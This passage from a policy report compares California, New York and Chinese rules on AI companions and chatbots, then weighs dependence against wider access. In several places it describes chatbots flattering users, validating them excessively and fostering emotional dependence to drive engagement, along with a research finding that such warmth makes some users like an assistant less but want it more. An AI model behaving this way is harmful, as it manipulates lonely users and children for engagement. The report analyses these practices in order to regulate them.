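| China's interim measures, since July 2026 | Everyone, with extra rules for minors and older people | No inducing of dependence; reminders every two hours | Only if they offer ongoing emotional interaction |

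#### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) applies to any system that gives human-like responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs". It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. Because the definition depends on what a system can do, Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect the law to cover some general-purpose chatbots too. Companies must have a protocol for conversations about suicide, and anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

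SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, keeps that definition and goes much further for children. It is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who had used ChatGPT and died by suicide in 2025. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires companies either to determine each user's age or to give everyone the child protections. The default settings limit children to one hour per session and two hours a day, and turn off push notifications and memory of earlier conversations. Only a parent can change these settings. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming emotions, expressing romantic interest in a child or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support.

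The daily limit applies to each company separately, so a child could use three companies' chatbots for two hours each. It also counts all conversation with a covered chatbot, including help with homework.

The evidence for switching off memory is weak. In trials by Kirk and colleagues and Akbulut and colleagues, adults whose assistant remembered them liked it no more, or felt no closer to it, than adults whose assistant did not. But memory could have a larger effect on children or over longer periods. The law is also meant to stop chatbots from returning to dangerous topics, which the trials did not examine.

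The law may miss the main problem with sycophancy. An earlier version, analysed in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), targeted excessive validation of users' preferences or desires for the sake of engagement. The final text targets "excessive praise or flattery", which is easier to spot in a transcript. But an assistant can agree with a user that his sister is in the wrong without complimenting him.

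SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's break reminders for minors. Eichen and Leong report that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 but most of the new duties start on 1 July, so for six months California appears to require neither the old reminders nor the new limits.

Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported the law. Trade associations objected that the earlier version was too prescriptive, and a group representing startups argued that the costs would fall disproportionately on small companies. OpenAI can afford risk assessments and independent audits more easily than a company of five people can.

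#### New York

New York's first law covers systems designed to simulate a lasting human-like relationship, as defined in the New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025). To be covered, a system must remember users, ask them unprompted questions about their emotions and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. The law exempts systems that are "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help. A company could argue that this exemption applies to its general-purpose assistant, even if a user like Ruth spends her evenings talking to it about her family. The maximum penalty is $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

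The second law, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), closes that gap for children. It covers almost any generative AI that holds a conversation. An assistant for technical help or research is exempt only if it can't respond on other topics. The law bans twelve features for minors, including flattery, personal opinions and any suggestion that the AI has a personal or professional relationship with the user. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

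One of the banned features is the use of personal information from an earlier session. If a pupil mentions her dyslexia on Monday, an assistant that adapts its explanations to it on Tuesday might break the law. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports a related criticism from Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit. Gluck says several of the law's categories are broad or undefined, so it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness becomes illegal.

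Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law on 28 October, nine weeks before it takes effect. Some teenagers' companions may therefore change abruptly on 1 January, much as Replika's did in 2023. The law doesn't require companies to warn users or help them through the change.

#### China

Five government agencies jointly issued China's rules, which took effect on 15 July 2026 (Economic Information Daily, *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect*, 2026). According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they cover services that simulate a personality to provide ongoing emotional interaction. Question-answering, work and education services are exempt if they don't do this. A general-purpose assistant can come under the rules if its company adds a companion feature, which requires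 a safety assessment first.

These rules protect adults more than the American laws do. Providers must not induce emotional dependence or design a service to replace real social contact. They must let people leave easily and give notice before closing a service. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider must display a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. Minors may not have virtual partners or virtual relatives.

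The fines reach only about $30,000, but the authorities can also order a company to stop providing the service, which is a far greater threat to a large company. The requirement to announce a closure applies when a whole service ends, so it might not cover replacing one model with another, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

#### What about adults?

Most of these rules would do little for Ruth, an adult who uses a general-purpose assistant mainly for work. At most, she would see an occasional notice about something she already knows.

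Governments could extend the stricter rules to adults, but an adult may reasonably prefer a warm companion. A widower who understands what his chatbot is may still enjoy talking to it more than spending the evening in silence. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the largest group came to like their assistant more as they came to want it more. A law that treated all attachment as harm would override their preference.

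One reply is that using an assistant changes what people want. After a month, people with relationship-seeking assistants scored about 6 points higher, out of 100, on wanting AI companionship in future than people with relationship-avoiding ones. A single session had no detectable effect a month later. So the widower's wish to continue may come partly from using the companion.

However, many good things, such as piano lessons, can also make people want more of them. The reply is stronger when wanting more brings no benefit, and the trial found no lasting gain in health. The reply justifies plain defaults, easy exits and clear information, which leave the decision to the adult, but it does not justify a ban.

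Rules that apply only to children also affect adults, because companies have to find out who is an adult. In New York, adults can't simply declare their age. Companies must offer at least one way to verify it that doesn't require government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the company, and they must delete the information afterwards. Adults who refuse to verify their age get the children's version.

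### Widening access

#### Free subscriptions

A free subscription removes one obstacle to access, the price. In 2025, Estonia began a national programme that gives secondary-school pupils AI assistants and trains their teachers, and OpenAI offered people in India a free year of a paid ChatGPT plan.

The number of accounts opened under such schemes would be a poor measure of whether they help. In Nigeria, pupils learned more English in a programme that combined an assistant with trained teachers and extra lessons. In Kenya, an assistant without such support seems to have left weaker businesses worse off. These trials differed in many other ways, but they suggest that a government should budget for teachers or advisers as well as subscriptions.

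A free offer that ends can also create dependence. If a shopkeeper in India hands his accounts to an assistant for a year and then can't afford the subscription, he may find it harder to do them himself than before. Such a scheme could reduce this risk by guaranteeing a basic version afterwards, or by teaching people to do the essential parts of the work themselves.

#### Open-weight models

Models are getting cheaper to run, and open-weight models also let a government or charity decide how its assistant behaves. Kirk and colleagues needed an open-weight model because their steering vector works by changing numbers inside the model. A health ministry could use the same method to run a plain, less relationship-seeking assistant in its clinics.

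A company could also make the model warmer and sell it as an AI girlfriend. Open weights make both uses possible, and they make laws aimed at operators harder to enforce because anyone can run a model at home. The ministry would also need staff to maintain the system, and many poorer countries lack such staff.

#### Did better Japanese bring more Japanese users?

Microsoft argues that more people use AI when models get better at their language. *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) reports that adoption accelerated in Asia in the first quarter, most of all in South Korea, Thailand and Japan, and attributes this partly to models getting better at Asian languages. Test scores show that models have improved in Japanese.

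The models' improved Japanese plausibly caused some of the rise in Japan's adoption, since people are unlikely to keep using an assistant that misunderstands them. But the same models also became better at programming, reasoning and handling images, which would attract users in any language. Worldwide adoption rose by 1.5 percentage points in the same quarter, so some of Japan's increase would probably have happened anyway. Japanese employers may also have introduced assistants at the same time. Growing use can also lead to better Japanese, because a larger market gives developers a reason to improve it.

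National adoption rates combine people in Japan who read English easily with those who don't, so comparing the two groups would help. Suppose adoption rose from 30% to 36% in the first group and from 15% to 25% in the second. The first group could already use an assistant in English, so better Japanese should matter less to them. The second group's 4-point larger increase would be some evidence that language caused part of the rise, provided that nothing else had affected the two groups differently.

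Even if language explains much of Japan's rise, the result might not carry over to Tigrinya. Developers working on a neglected language may first have to pay people to record and write it, and many speakers would still need a phone and an internet connection. Supporting these languages is also worthwhile for safety, because an assistant can't refer someone to a crisis line if it doesn't recognise that they are describing suicide.

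#### Training and human service

Training can help people who have an assistant but get little from it. Danish workers often said that one reason they didn't use ChatGPT was that they needed training. The most useful lessons might include practice with questions whose answers the teacher knows, because in experiments by Jones and colleagues, people became wary of a bad assistant only when they learned the right answers. Such lessons take teachers' time, and their details go out of date when the model changes.

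Services need to keep a phone line staffed by people for those who can't or won't use an assistant. Each call costs more as fewer people phone, but organisations can reduce that cost by sharing a line. If ten clinics that each get 2,000 calls a year shared one line that cost $40,000 a year, each call would cost $2 instead of $20. The staff would know less about each clinic, but an elderly patient who doesn't use an assistant could still book his own appointment. The line would also keep working when the assistant failed.

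### When the two aims conflict

Suppose a government gives assistants to a million people who have never had one. Many would benefit, but if Kirk and colleagues' estimate of one extra person in 23 held for these new users, making the default version warm rather than cold would add about 43,000 people who liked the assistant less but wanted it more. The government could avoid this extra risk by choosing the cold version, with almost no loss of usefulness.

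The company supplying the assistant might prefer the warm version, depending on how it earns money. Suppose each conversation costs 0.2 cents in computing and brings in 1 cent from advertising. A user who has ten more conversations a day then adds $29 a year to the company's profit. Under a flat subscription, the same user would cost the company an extra $7 a year. Subscriptions therefore weaken the incentive to encourage frequent use, but they don't remove it, because attached users are more likely to renew.

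The California committee's analysis quotes the researchers' conclusion about sycophancy: "The very feature that causes harm also drives engagement". A government that pays for subscriptions can avoid rewarding engagement by paying a fixed amount per person instead of per conversation. Its contract could also require the company to report on users' skills and well-being after several months. Poorer countries have less bargaining power and may have to accept the free version with advertisements.

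Changing how an assistant behaves can usually help with both dependence and unequal access, because it doesn't exclude anyone. Examples include a plainer default and a tutor that gives hints, like the one that prevented the fall in Turkish pupils' exam scores. Training people to check answers makes an assistant more useful to them and reduces overreliance. Keeping the option of help from a person protects both people who don't use assistants and people who depend on one that stops working.

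Restrictions on who can use an assistant, and for how long, more often reduce dependence but make access less equal. A two-hour limit might help a lonely teenager who talks to an AI companion all evening, but it could also stop a pupil with no tutor from finishing her revision, while her richer classmate can ask a human tutor. Age checks are also hardest for people without documents or a suitable phone, unless companies offer other methods.

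Limits could apply only to companionship, not to study or work. China's rules do something similar by exempting education services and work assistants. But people often use a single assistant for both companionship and work or study, as Ruth does. To limit only companionship, the company would have to classify her conversations continuously, which means examining the most private things she types.
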